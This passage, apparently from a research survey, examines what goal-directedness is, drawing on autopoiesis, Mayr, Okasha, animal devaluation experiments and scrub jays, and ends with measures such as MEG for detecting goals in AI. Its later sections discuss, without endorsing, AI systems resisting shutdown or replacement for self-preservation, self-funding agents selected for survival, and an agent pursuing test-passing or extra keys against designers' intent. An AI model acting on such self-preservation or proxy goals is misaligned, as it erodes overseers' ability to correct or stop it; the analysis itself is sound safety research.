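Much of what animals and people do has little to do with staying alive. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama try to explain such behaviour by extending self-maintenance from metabolism to habits. Each time an animal exercises a habit, it reinforces the conditions in its nerves, muscles and surroundings that support the habit. They compare a single habit to a parasite. In their account, an animal has purposes of its own only when many habits depend on one another and together make up a way of life that the animal can keep up or lose.

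On this view, maintaining the whole web of habits is the highest goal, and other goals are means to it at various levels. Barandiaran and Rama imagine a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The guest tries the refrigerator, the pantry and a shop, finally finds some at a café, then returns to look for the glass. If the café had not had any, the guest might have settled for another drink, because the ginger ale was a means to feeling at home among friends.

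Barandiaran and Rama also require more of goal-directed behaviour than Nagel's plasticity and persistence. The behaviour must begin in relation to the goal. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking down the street to find it, though they do bend down to pick it up. How the behaviour ends must also depend on whether it succeeded. The agent moves on to something else after success, but after failure it tries again, changes its method, or gives up and turns to another goal that makes sense given the rest of its life. A faulty washing machine that repeats the same programme forever is persistent in a way, but it does so regardless of whether the clothes are clean.

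The main example is an experiment with infants that goes back to Piaget. An adult hides a toy in place A while an infant of 8 to 12 months watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds of this, the adult hides the toy in place B as the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. The mistake becomes more common after more rounds with A, and older infants make it only after longer delays, about five seconds at ten months compared with three at eight months. Infants do much better if they sit for the searches at A and stand for the search at B.

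Barandiaran and Rama say that the infant is after the toy and makes an error, because a habit of going to A conflicts with the aim of getting the toy. If a goal were simply the place where behaviour ends up, going to A would count as success. They have decent evidence. Infants change direction if the target moves while they are on their way to it, and they look at the adults more after searching and finding nothing. Some reportedly go straight on to B, but Barandiaran and Rama found little published on what infants do immediately after the mistake, and relied only on what experimental psychologists told them.

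This evidence shows that the infant adjusts its behaviour in relation to the toy, which a defender of the feedback account would also accept, but none of it concerns self-maintenance. The claim that looking for the toy is the infant's own goal because it helps sustain a web of habits comes from the theory. An infant who never finds the toy is in no danger, and it is hard to say what observation would show that its web of habits had been damaged.

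### Chemicals that make each other

In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas mainly criticises autopoiesis and the theories that grew out of it. He argues that some chemistry meets the definition without having any purpose. In autocatalysis, the products of a reaction speed up their own production. Suppose molecule P speeds up the formation of Q, and Q speeds up the formation of P. Neither is used up in the reaction it assists, so both are constraints, and each depends on the other. That looks like closure, but it would be odd to say the mixture was trying to do something.

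Defenders have given several replies. Mossio and colleagues deny that a catalyst that only makes copies of itself has a function, because everything in the mixture contributes in the same way. If some molecules began to build a membrane that kept the raw materials concentrated, the catalysts and the membrane would have different jobs and therefore functions. Mossio and Bich add that they know of no clear example, outside theoretical models, of a non-living chemical network with closure. They expect that any real one would be complex enough to be "at the edge" of biology, in which case they would accept that it had purposes.

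Bich's reply is the strongest, because nothing regulates the mixture of P and Q. But if a build-up of P slowed the reaction that makes P, the mixture would have a crude regulator, and most people would be no more willing to say it had a purpose. Defenders of the account therefore have to set a minimum amount of regulation, and any minimum looks somewhat arbitrary. They could say instead that purposes come in degrees, but they would then be close to accepting the marble as minimally goal-directed, which they wanted to avoid.

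García-Valdecasas also objects that closure does not identify who or what ultimately benefits from a system's activity, and that self-organizing processes tend to use up the conditions that sustain them, as a flame uses up its wax. In his own theory, teleodynamics, purposes appear when several such processes depend on one another and each limits the others' tendency to run down.

### Donkeys, geese and salmon

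Sperm does not help the animal that produces it stay alive. A greylag goose that calls to stop its young from trying to fly too early gets no benefit from the call either. If functions are contributions to self-maintenance, as the organizational account holds, neither the sperm nor the call has a function. Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, argue that solving this problem turns the organizational account into a version of the selection account.

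Saborido, Mossio and Moreno proposed in 2011 that sperm belongs to a larger self-maintaining system that includes both parents and offspring. Artiga and Martínez reply that this larger system is simply a lineage. On that view, donkey sperm would have its function because earlier sperm helped produce later donkeys, which explains why donkey sperm exists now. This is very similar to what defenders of the selection account have always said. The organizational account would also lose its claimed advantage of basing a part's function on what the part does in the present system.

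Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, answer that Artiga and Martínez misunderstand closure. Even within one body, the dependence between parts is spread out in time. The heart at one moment maintains the lungs at the next, and those lungs maintain the heart a moment later. This chain of events becomes a circle only when we ignore time and treat the earlier and later heart as the same heart. They apply the same reasoning across generations. If we treat the hearts, lungs and sperm of parents and offspring as recurring parts of one organization, the sperm helps maintain that organization and the organization maintains the sperm.

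The reply works better for hearts than for sperm. An animal's heart today is the same organ it had yesterday, and we can track it from day to day. A donkey's sperm and the sperm that produced that donkey are different cells from different animals. The best reason for treating them as the same part is that one descends from the other, which reintroduces history into the explanation.

The dispute also affects accounts of goals. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so if a salmon's goals all came from its own survival, its journey upstream would be a mistake. If they come from the survival of the larger system, the goal preserves something other than the organism that pursues it. In either case, self-preservation cannot be the source of every goal that living things pursue.

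### Machines that people maintain

The parameters of a trained network are good examples of constraints, because they shape every calculation that turns a question into an answer, and the calculation leaves them unchanged. But current models don't produce or repair the hardware they run on, and answering questions does nothing to keep the parameters in storage or the chips cool. Data centre staff do that and replace chips that fail.

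On this account, a chess program, a language model that answers one question and an agent that repairs software are all like the torpedo, in that they may serve purposes but have none of their own. A bacterium is far less capable than any of these AI systems at almost everything, yet it has a purpose of its own, which is to stay alive, and it swims toward richer water to do so. If the account is right, greater capability is no reason to expect a system to have goals of its own.

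Several writers have reached this conclusion about AI. The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas people give an algorithm its target. In *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents, partly because they do not generate their own norms or goals. López-Díaz and Gershenson are more cautious in *A Matter of Time* (2026). They agree that the purpose of a conventional artefact typically comes from outside, but they treat the source of a system's purposes as one consideration among several and don't think it separates every organism from every possible machine.

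This caution seems right, because an AI's dependence on other things proves little. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) considers the objection that a language model is not self-sustaining because it depends on machines and code it does not make. Animals also depend on things they do not make, such as oxygen and plants. Mossio and colleagues say explicitly that self-maintenance does not mean independence. The test is whether the system's own activity maintains some of the constraints that make that activity possible. Today's models don't do this, but the account doesn't rule out a machine that does.

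*Against Coercion* (2026) observes that most publicly available language models act only in response to requests because engineers designed them that way. It adds that developers are now removing this limit by running models continuously and letting them monitor their surroundings.

Barandiaran and Rama's version of the account may be easier for a machine to satisfy, since habits do not require a metabolism. Using a network does not normally change its parameters, so a pattern of behaviour does not strengthen itself through use as a habit does. Some patterns get stronger during training, but only because an external reward strengthens them. An agent that keeps notes between sessions comes closer. If it writes down that a method worked, it is more likely to use that method again and to write another note in its favour. A few such notes would be more like the parasite than the way of life,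 but it is unclear how large and interdependent a collection would have to be before it counted as a way of life.

### An agent that pays for its own computing

*OpenLife* (2026), a paper on artificial life with language-model agents, adopts this tradition's idea that life-like autonomy means acting in ways that contribute to one's own continued existence. Suppose, for example, that a language-model agent rents a computer for $20 a day and earns $30 a day by repairing software. Its earnings pay for the computer it needs to keep working. When business is poor, it looks for more customers or moves to a cheaper machine.

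This agent has much of what the account requires. It has routines for finding work, doing it and paying bills, and each helps keep the others running. It also regulates itself by changing what it does when money runs short. It may not matter that a person told the agent to stay solvent, since the organizational account concerns how a system works now, not how it came to work that way.

A defender could object that the agent buys a service and makes or mends nothing itself, while an animal turns food into new cells. That's a real difference, but people buy food that others grow, and some stay alive with pacemakers that others make. Mossio and Bich also allow that a system with living things among its parts might have closure, so the technicians who look after the agent's computer do not automatically disqualify it. The account grew out of the study of metabolism, and it is unclear whether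 paying for a repair counts as maintaining oneself under it.

Backups cause a stranger problem. Organisms usually cannot stop and start again, although bacterial spores come close. If someone keeps a copy of the agent on a disk, the agent will not be lost when it runs out of money. Its existence would then no longer depend on what it does, so copying a file could seemingly take away its goals. Defenders might answer that the goals belong to the running process, which still ends when the money runs out. But the running agent would behave the same way whether or not the copy existed, so the copy is irrelevant to predicting what the agent would do to earn its $20.

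### Survival as a source of goals and as a means

Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because that would stop it from pursuing its goal of playing chess. A bacterium, by contrast, swims in order to stay alive. On the organizational account, self-preservation comes first and gives rise to the other goals. *Against Coercion* supports Omohundro's view of AI, arguing that a system with long-term goals has to keep track of its own continued operation to achieve them.

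The two views lead to different predictions. If the robot's goal is for good chess to be played, it has no reason to resist being replaced by a better player, but it does have a reason to resist being reprogrammed to play Go. A machine whose basic goal was to keep itself running would resist being replaced, but it would switch to Go if that paid for its electricity. So if an AI system resists interference, it would be useful to find out whether it is trying to preserve its task or to keep itself running.

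The argument from instrumental convergence never assumed a basic urge to survive, so it is not weakened by the fact that current AI systems do not maintain themselves. If developers did build machines that maintained themselves, those machines would have a second reason to resist shutdown, whatever their task and whether or not they were maximizers. Competition could make this worse. If thousands of agents had to pay for their own computing, those that could not cover their costs would disappear, and the survivors would tend to be good at staying in business, whatever their makers had intended.

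### Purposes from outside

A torpedo can sink a ship without having a purpose of its own. Its steering responds to the ship's noise in the same way whether we say that it has a goal or that it only serves the navy's. Barandiaran and Rama accept that artefacts may be goal-directed toward ends set by a designer or user, and deny only that artefacts are "genuinely teleological". The argument about AI needs only this weaker kind of goal-directedness. A machine that could keep overcoming obstacles to a harmful outcome would be just as dangerous to the people in its way if its purpose came from outside.

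The distinction may matter for other questions, such as whether anything can go well or badly for the machine itself. The facts behind it also have some practical importance, because an AI system that cannot repair its hardware will not long outlast the people who can, which gives them some power over it. That power is limited, because the system could do great harm before the hardware failed, and one that planned ahead could avoid losing the people it needed.

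The division into intrinsic and extrinsic purposes also leaves out a case that is important for safety. The agent that kept collecting keys after it had enough to open every chest was not doing what its designers wanted, and the extra keys didn't help keep it running. Its pursuit of keys was therefore neither extrinsic, in the usual sense, nor intrinsic. To explain why it headed for keys rather than chests, we would have to look at what inside the agent was steering it.

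## Goals as inner representations, and how biologists test for them

Ernst Mayr looked for the source of goals inside the organism. He thought a salmon heads for the stream where it hatched because it carries a program that specifies where the journey should end. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024), he wrote that a bird starting its migration and an insect choosing its host plant act purposefully because of their programming, but that a historical process such as evolution cannot act purposefully.

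### From programs to representations

Okasha explains that, for Mayr, an evolved program guides a goal-directed process and encodes the endpoint at which the process stops. The program exists before the process starts, so the future doesn't have to cause anything. Mayr was thinking mainly of instructions in DNA, but he allowed that learning can modify some programs. He called these programs open and thought most complex animal behaviour came from them.

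Nagel found the idea of an open program obscure. He also thought Mayr's view was too broad, since the knee reflex is programmed but has no goal. His main objection was that nobody can see the program. We judge that a salmon is heading home by watching it, so Nagel wanted a definition that referred only to behaviour. Okasha answers that Nagel confused what makes a process goal-directed with how people usually recognize one. A doctor can similarly recognize measles by the rash, even though the rash isn't what makes the illness measles.

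Other objections to the genetic program are stronger. Mayr's program is supposed to start the process and carry the instructions for it. But whether a gene is active often depends on conditions outside the genome, including some outside the organism. Okasha concludes that the program is at best a metaphor, and one that favours genetic causes over environmental ones without good reason.

He suggests keeping Mayr's idea of an inner cause but dropping the program. Goal-directed processes may all involve an inner state that represents the outcome and helps cause the behaviour. In the simplest case, the system compares the represented outcome with its actual situation and acts to reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious, though a conscious intention would be one example.

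This proposal handles the cases that purely behavioural accounts could not. The marble has no goal, because nothing in it represents the bottom of the bowl. A salmon can still have the goal of reaching a stream that has dried up, because it carries a record of that stream. The proposal also fits people better than Nagel's conditions of persistence and plasticity do. People often give up after one failure or switch to another aim, and when they do, they meet neither condition even though they were pursuing a goal.

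On this account, even the two thermostats that behave identically in every room have different goals, because one stores a target of 20 degrees and the other stores 19 and runs a small extra heater. Someone who knew what each device stored could predict that the second would hold the room at a lower temperature if its extra heater broke.

Okasha is less sure that the account covers everything biologists have called goal-directed. To include a tadpole's growth into a frog, we would have to say that something in the tadpole's genome represents the adult frog. Some philosophers defend this, but it is more controversial than saying that a brain represents the world. It is also hard to say in general what makes an inner state stand for one thing rather than another. And representing an outcome is not enough to make it a goal, because the inner state also has to act as a target. A rat that knows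 a maze has some record of the dead ends as well as the food, but it isn't trying to reach the dead ends.

Beni and Friston propose a different successor to Mayr's program. They distinguish systems that only respond to what is happening from systems that can also model what their possible actions would lead to. In the second kind of system, a goal is an intended future state, which may not come about. On their view, people can have such goals, unlike the weather. A thermostat's stored target would not count as a goal in this sense, because the thermostat has no model of what its heating will do.

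### A lever and a spoiled food

Psychologists had been arguing about whether animals act for the sake of outcomes since the 1890s, when Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by actions such as pulling a string. The cats clawed at everything at first and escaped faster with practice, but Thorndike saw no sign that they understood why the door opened. He concluded that success merely strengthens the link between a situation and a response. On this theory, the cat pulls the string because it is in the box, not because it expects the door to open.

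*Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2008) describes how Edward Tolman challenged this. Tolman's rats ran a maze nine times for bran mash, which they like, and on the tenth run found a sunflower seed instead. They were slower on the eleventh run, which suggests that they had expected the mash. But a follower of Thorndike could reply that the less appealing seed had itself weakened the habit of running.

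Anthony Dickinson, a psychologist at Cambridge, used two criteria to separate goal-directed actions from habits. To count as goal-directed, an action must depend on both whether the animal currently wants the outcome (the goal criterion) and whether the action still causes that outcome (the instrumental criterion).

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested the goal criterion on hungry rats. The rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food and received another kind regardless of whether they pressed. According to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, the rats earned 50 rewards at one per press and then 50 more at about one for every nine presses. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with a nausea-inducing drug, giving half the rats an aversion to the earned food and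 the other half an aversion to the free food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but it no longer delivered food.

The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Nausea alone can't explain this, because both groups had acquired equally strong aversions. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing brought a nasty food, because no food came. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad.

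Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla made the test more specific in 1985. They used two foods, sugar solution and pellets, and taught each rat to press a lever for one and pull a chain for the other. After the experimenters put the rats off one food, the rats did less of the action that had earned it and carried on with the other action. So each rat had apparently learned which action produced which food.

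### Practice can remove the goal

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. He trained some rats in each group to dislike the food, then tested both groups with a lever that delivered nothing. In the 100-reward group, the rats trained to dislike the food pressed less than the others, but in the 500-reward group they pressed about as often. When the lever delivered food again, they cut back too, so they had learned to dislike the food even though this had not affected their pressing in the first test.

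Blaisdell notes that rats usually have to taste a spoiled food again before its new value affects their actions, and attributes some early failures to experimenters who left out this step. The missing step can't easily explain the difference between Adams's two groups, since both were treated the same way after training. Nelson lists several later studies that support the general finding.

The rats that had received 500 rewards were more practised, but their behaviour was less goal-directed. This is some of the clearest evidence in biology that an animal can be competent at a task without pursuing its outcome, even when it is able to pursue outcomes. A habit works well as long as conditions stay as they were during training. Grace's household robot, with its huge stock of reflexes, would be an extreme case of this kind of competence.

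Extended training doesn't always produce habits. When Colwill and Rescorla trained rats with several actions and several foods, even the heavily practised actions remained sensitive to the value of the food. The reward schedule also matters. When food became available only after a certain time, extra presses gained the rats little, and they formed habits sooner than when more presses always meant more food. Dickinson and his colleagues suggested that an animal remains sensitive to the outcome as long as it experiences a connection between how it acts and what it gets. If something similar holds for machines, training on thousands of varied tasks should produce fewer habits than training on one. The comparison between rats and neural networks is loose, though, and is weak evidence until someone tests the networks themselves.

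An animal can also fail the test because the experimenter changed the wrong thing. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) describe rats that are made thirsty instead of hungry. The rats work harder for sugar water only once they have had the chance to try it while thirsty, so an experimenter who tests them before then might wrongly conclude that they have only a habit. Research on people faces a similar problem. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if an experiment fails to make the outcome worthless, people may sensibly go on working for it, and the researchers will mistake a goal-directed action for a habit.

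### Does the animal know what its action does?

Experimenters test the instrumental criterion by changing the connection between action and outcome. They may start giving the animal the food even when it doesn't act, or withhold the food whenever it does. In a 1998 experiment that Nelson describes, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for pellets. Some rats earned 120 pellets on each lever and others earned 360. Then a sugar solution began to arrive about every 30 seconds on average, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still delivered pellets. The rats with less training pressed the delaying lever less than the other one, while those with more training kept pressing both.

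Pigeons can do much worse, repeatedly losing food by pecking at the signal for it. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming and pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food each time the bird pecked. Because the signal no longer led to food, the bird gradually lost interest and stopped pecking. The food then returned, which made the signal attractive again, so the bird resumed pecking and lost the food. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and such cycles often continue indefinitely.

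The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal in this position might reasonably believe its action works if it still gets food some of the time. The cycle is evidence against this. The pigeon starts pecking again because it got food by holding back, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it believed that pecking worked.

Okasha thinks the instrumental criterion is too strict, and cites Allen and Bekoff among others who agree. To pass it, an animal must be able to work out something like "if I did this, I would get that". But an animal might act on simpler states resembling beliefs and desires without being able to learn how its actions cause their outcomes. He would count behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible and seemingly intelligent that it can't feasibly be explained without such states, though he admits that this criterion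 is vaguer.

The strict criterion is the relevant one for the argument about AI, though Okasha may be right about what it takes to have a goal. A machine that could not represent the effects of its actions might be persistent and even destructive, but it would have no reason to seek money or computing power as a means to something else. Okasha's alternative also depends on our ability to think of other explanations, and people have often been bad at this.

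### Jays that hide food twice

Western scrub jays hide food to eat later, and other jays steal it if they saw where it was hidden. *Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays* summarizes the precautions that jays hiding food take when another jay is watching. They prefer to hide it in the shade, behind barriers or far from the onlooker, and they may move it once the onlooker has gone.

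Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton tested whether the jays respond to having been watched. Each bird hid worms three times with another jay in the next cage and three times in private, and always recovered them in private. The birds moved a larger proportion of the worms to new places when another jay had watched them hide the worms. In a second experiment, the birds hid worms in one tray while another jay watched and in a different tray while alone. Several hours later they got both trays back at once and moved more of the worms from the tray they had used while watched. No other jay was watching by then, so the difference must have come from something the birds retained.

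Clayton, Emery and Dickinson explain such behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and memories to the jays. *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* presents a computer model in which the jays don't need to understand what the onlooker knows. In the model, stress makes a bird hide more food, and a dominant onlooker causes stress. A bird that hides food in front of a dominant onlooker also remembers less well where it put the food. When it later looks in the wrong place and finds nothing, it behaves as if a thief had been there and starts hiding food again.

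The model predicts that a real theft should also make jays hide more. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* describes a test of this prediction, and its title gives the conclusion. Ostojić, Legg and colleagues (2017) report in *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies in California scrub-jays* that the birds' precautions also vary with what the onlooker currently wants. An evolved rule such as "move whatever another bird saw you hide" could still explain some of this behavior, even if the jays don't represent the goal of keeping food safe. But the rule has to get more complicated to cover each new finding, which makes it easier to accept that the jays represent an outcome.

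### Portia's detours

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spider that preys on other spiders, often by an indirect route. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes an experiment in which prey was placed in one of two trays, each of which the spider could reach only by climbing a bent metal rod. The spider looked over the scene for a while from a pedestal in the middle, then climbed down and walked to the correct rod, even when this meant going away from the prey and losing sight of it.

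Okasha, following the psychologist Louise Barrett, reports that experiments have found a simple visual rule behind this apparent planning. At each moment, the direction the spider moves depends on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, and in its surroundings this is enough to lead it along the most direct path to the prey. On this reading, an observer who explained the detour as planned would be attributing to the spider a plan it doesn't have, and would also be less likely to discover the rule.

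Other researchers think *Portia* does plan. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes a more demanding experiment, in which a spider on a tower could see two displays, one with lures made from prey spiders and the other with dead leaves. Water surrounded the apparatus, and these spiders avoid getting wet, so to reach the lures they first had to climb down and walk directly away from them. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports a similar test on 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders. The spiders could neither see nor smell the prey from the base of the tower, but in every species significantly more of them chose the correct path than expected by chance.

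These results show that the spiders remember something after the prey disappears. This could be a whole route with prey at the end, or only the place where the right path begins. A visual rule might pick out that place while the spider is still on the tower, and in the experiment with 15 species, the spiders seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down. So a visual rule and a short memory might still explain the behavior, although the evidence that *Portia* never plans is weaker than Okasha's summary suggests.

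*Portia* may plan, but its skill at detours is not good evidence that it does, because a simple rule could produce much of the same behaviour. That does not make the simple rule the right default. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that researchers should choose their starting assumption based on everything they know about the animal. Jumping and wolf spiders have the largest brain regions for learning and memory of any arachnids, and *Portia* hunts varied prey in varied ways, so there is some reason to expect complex cognition.

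Heyes and Dickinson explain why such mistakes are easy to make. Evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, so even behaviour that involves no beliefs or desires looks rational there. Experimenters can tell the two kinds of behaviour apart only by changing how the world normally works. Training fits an AI system to its tasks in much the same way, so good performance on familiar tasks is weak evidence that the system represents what the tasks are for.

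### Looking inside the brain

Recordings from mice come closer to showing the inner states that the representation account requires. El-Gaby and colleagues reported in 2024 that cells in the frontal cortex track a mouse's progress through a task. The mice collected rewards at four places in a repeating order. Many cells fired at a particular stage of the journey to the next reward, such as halfway, whether the journey was long or short.

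Such a cell's activity depends on where the next reward is, not only on the mouse's location or the distance it has run, so the brain must contain information about an outcome the mouse has not yet reached. But the recordings alone don't show that the cells make the mouse go there, just as a car's display can show that a trip is 70% complete without steering the car. They also don't show that the mouse still wants the reward. To find out, researchers would have to change the cells' activity and see whether the mouse changed course, and spoil one of the rewards and see whether the mouse stopped going there.

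Nelson describes rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain. These rats pressed a lever less for a spoiled food, even after training that would normally produce a habit. Damage to the rear of the inner part instead made rats' actions habitual. In another experiment, researchers trained rats until they had a habit, then temporarily switched off a small region of the frontal cortex, and the rats became sensitive to the food's value again.

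The rats had apparently known all along that pressing brings this food, but something had kept that knowledge from controlling their behaviour. An animal's brain can therefore represent an outcome that isn't the animal's goal at that moment. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* describes a more detailed way to study this, in which experimenters inhibited particular connections between brain regions and then tested the same rats on both of Dickinson's criteria.

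### Are goals in the observer's eye?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would say that it is a mistake to search for a real goal behind the behaviour. He saw no sharp line between a system that truly has beliefs and desires and one that only behaves as if it did. He called treating a system as if it has them "the intentional stance", and thought the only question was whether taking this stance is useful. He thought it often helps researchers who study animal behaviour find hypotheses they can test.

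The intentional stance has obvious appeal for AI. If an agent behaves in every situation as though it wants money, people who have to deal with it may not care whether it really does. Bourrat and colleagues note that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and easier to work with than step-by-step ones, but warn that they may leave out critical details. For example, the hypotheses that *Portia* plans a route to its prey and that it follows horizontal lines make the same predictions in many places, but different ones where the lines lead nowhere. Someone who takes the intentional stance will find out which prediction is more accurate only after the spider has gone the wrong way, and with a dangerous machine it would be better to know beforehand.

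Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line, but points out that clear cases could still exist on each side of a blurred one. He also gives a reason to suspect that people project goals onto nature. Mayr and Nagel both assumed they knew which processes were goal-directed, then looked for what these had in common. Yet a tadpole's growth, the regrowth of a salamander's leg and a salmon's journey work in entirely different ways, and understanding one doesn't help us understand the others. Perhaps they share only that each looks to us like the work of someone with an aim.

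Okasha doesn't extend this to everything. If inner representations cause much of what people do, he sees every reason to think they do so in some other animals, since those animals share our ancestry and have similar nervous systems. He thinks goal-directedness in the broad sense is an objective property only if the processes share some internal feature, and that a representation of the outcome is the best candidate. If they share none, he would accept the projection view. The ethologist David McFarland went further and held that even our belief in our own goals is a delusion that natural selection built into us.

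The projection view casts more doubt on the word "goal" than on the worry about AI. It might show that a thermostat, a frog and a language model have nothing important in common, but not that any particular machine lacks an inner target, which depends on how that machine works. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a harder problem for anyone who looks for goals inside a system. Even if a mouse is clearly heading for cheese, its goal could be this piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and a description of its inner states may not show which.

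### Six systems, and what to look for in a model

On the representation account, the marble has no goal. The torpedo is a less clear case than it was on the feedback account. If it turns toward the louder side, like an insect flying toward a light, it needs no inner state that stands for the ship. If it stores the sound of a certain kind of ship and searches for a match, it represents a target. The bacterium compares the concentration of food now with the concentration a moment ago, so it has a very short memory, but nothing in it stands for the richer water it will reach. Some biologists credit single cells with a kind of knowledge, but it's doubtful that this amounts to representing an outcome.

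A chess program that looks ahead is the clearest case of the six. It represents positions that have not occurred, scores them, and uses the scores to choose its move. If a programmer reversed the scoring, so that defeat counted as victory, the program would start playing to lose on its next move, just as the rats with little training stopped pressing for a spoiled food. A program that had learned a good reply to each kind of position, without looking ahead, would keep playing to win until someone retrained it. The two programs might be equally strong, but only the one that looks ahead clearly has checkmate as its goal.

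A language model could have a goal even while answering a single question. Suppose that before it begins a line of verse, it has an inner state that represents the rhyme at the end, and that altering this state changes all the words leading up to the rhyme. The rhyme would then be a goal that lasts for one line. If the model merely produced each word from the ones before it, the rhyme would be an outcome but not a goal.

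The agent that repairs software usually works from a written instruction, which represents working software and influences each step. So the agent can have a goal that the same network lacks when it answers a question. However, an inner state that represents passing the tests may guide the agent's choices instead.

To find such a state, researchers would have to change it and see whether the system then pursued the new outcome, by suitable means, in situations unlike those it had met in training. Showing that they can read the outcome off the network's activity isn't enough, for the same reason that recordings from mice aren't enough. They would also want to know whether the system stopped pursuing the outcome when it no longer served a purpose, and whether the same state guided behavior in other tasks. A goal that lasts only as long as an instruction is much less worrying than one that is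 present whatever the instruction.

Researchers can copy a network, alter one part of its activity and run it again from the same starting point, which Dickinson could not do with his rats. But a search that finds nothing would not prove that there is no goal. The researchers might have changed the wrong thing, like the experimenters who made their rats thirsty before the rats had tried sugar water in that state.

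## Testing AI systems for goals

Since 2024, several research groups have tried to measure goal-directedness in AI, some from a system's behavior and others from its internal workings. Every measure relies on some account of what a goal is. Some measures give an unskilled system a low score even if its goal is clear, while others are meant to correct for skill, so the choice of measure can affect whether more capable systems appear more goal-directed.

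### Predicting a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a measurement. In its main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and makes one move. The measure is how much better we predict the move by assuming the mouse wants the cheese than by tossing a coin.

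A mouse that wants cheese may still miss it, so the prediction has to allow for mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues consider a range of model mice, from one that moves at random to one that never misses. For each level of success, they use the most random model that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing else about the mouse except the goal. For a single decision, the model chooses move *d* with a probability proportional to exp(β × EU(*d*)), where EU(*d*) is the move's expected utility and β measures how reliably the model picks the better move. The model moves at random when β is 0 and almost always goes to the cheese when β is very large.

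The score is the improvement in prediction that the best-fitting model gives:

MEG = max E[Σ (log p(*d*) − log(1/*n*))]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". The maximum in the formula is over all values of β, and the sum covers every decision the system makes. p(*d*) is the probability the model gave to the move the system actually made, and *n* is the number of moves it could have made. E is the average over the system's behaviour.

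Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A coin toss gets ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that such consistent avoidance is no accident, but they suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who finds a positive score odd.

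The highest possible MEG score grows with the number of decisions. For ten choices between two moves, the maximum is 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as a measure of how much evidence there is for a goal. A system could score higher on a long task than on a short one just because there was more behaviour to observe.

They also tried the measure in a simple game in which an agent crosses a 4-by-10 grid. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes blows the agent one square too far towards it. An agent that always made the best move scored 37.8. One that made a tenth of its moves at random scored 2.4, and one that made half its moves at random scored 0.2. The cliff probably explains the steep drop. An agent trying to avoid the cliff would almost never step off it, so a few random steps make that aim a poor predictor of its behaviour. A clumsy system with a clear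 goal can therefore score almost as low as a system with no goal.

Like the original feedback account, MEG uses only behaviour, but it describes every goal with a utility function. It therefore treats a goal-directed system as a maximizer that makes mistakes. Even a thermostat would score well, so a high score is not evidence that a system is the kind of maximizer that the argument about power depends on.

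The score also depends on which variables the utility function can refer to. If it can refer to the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score, as Shah's twitching creature would. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing other variables, such as where the agent ends up. They add that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little, since the model's actions consist of producing that text.

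Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is a measure that has trouble separating ends from means. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" proves that if a system can affect a target only through some intermediate step, it will score at least as high for the step as for the target. For example, a cook who can please a guest only through the meal will seem at least as intent on making the meal as on pleasing the guest. This helps detect goals early, because a system working toward something next week must also look goal-directed toward the intermediate results it needs tomorrow. But the argument from instrumental convergence depends on the difference between what an agent wants for its own sake and what it wants as a means, and MEG can't always tell them apart.

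### The mouse with no cheese

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such measures fail even in simple cases. They imagine the same mouse in a grid with no cheese. Since no strategy gets any cheese, all strategies are equally good, and a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about both behave optimally whatever they do. Replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes has a similar effect.

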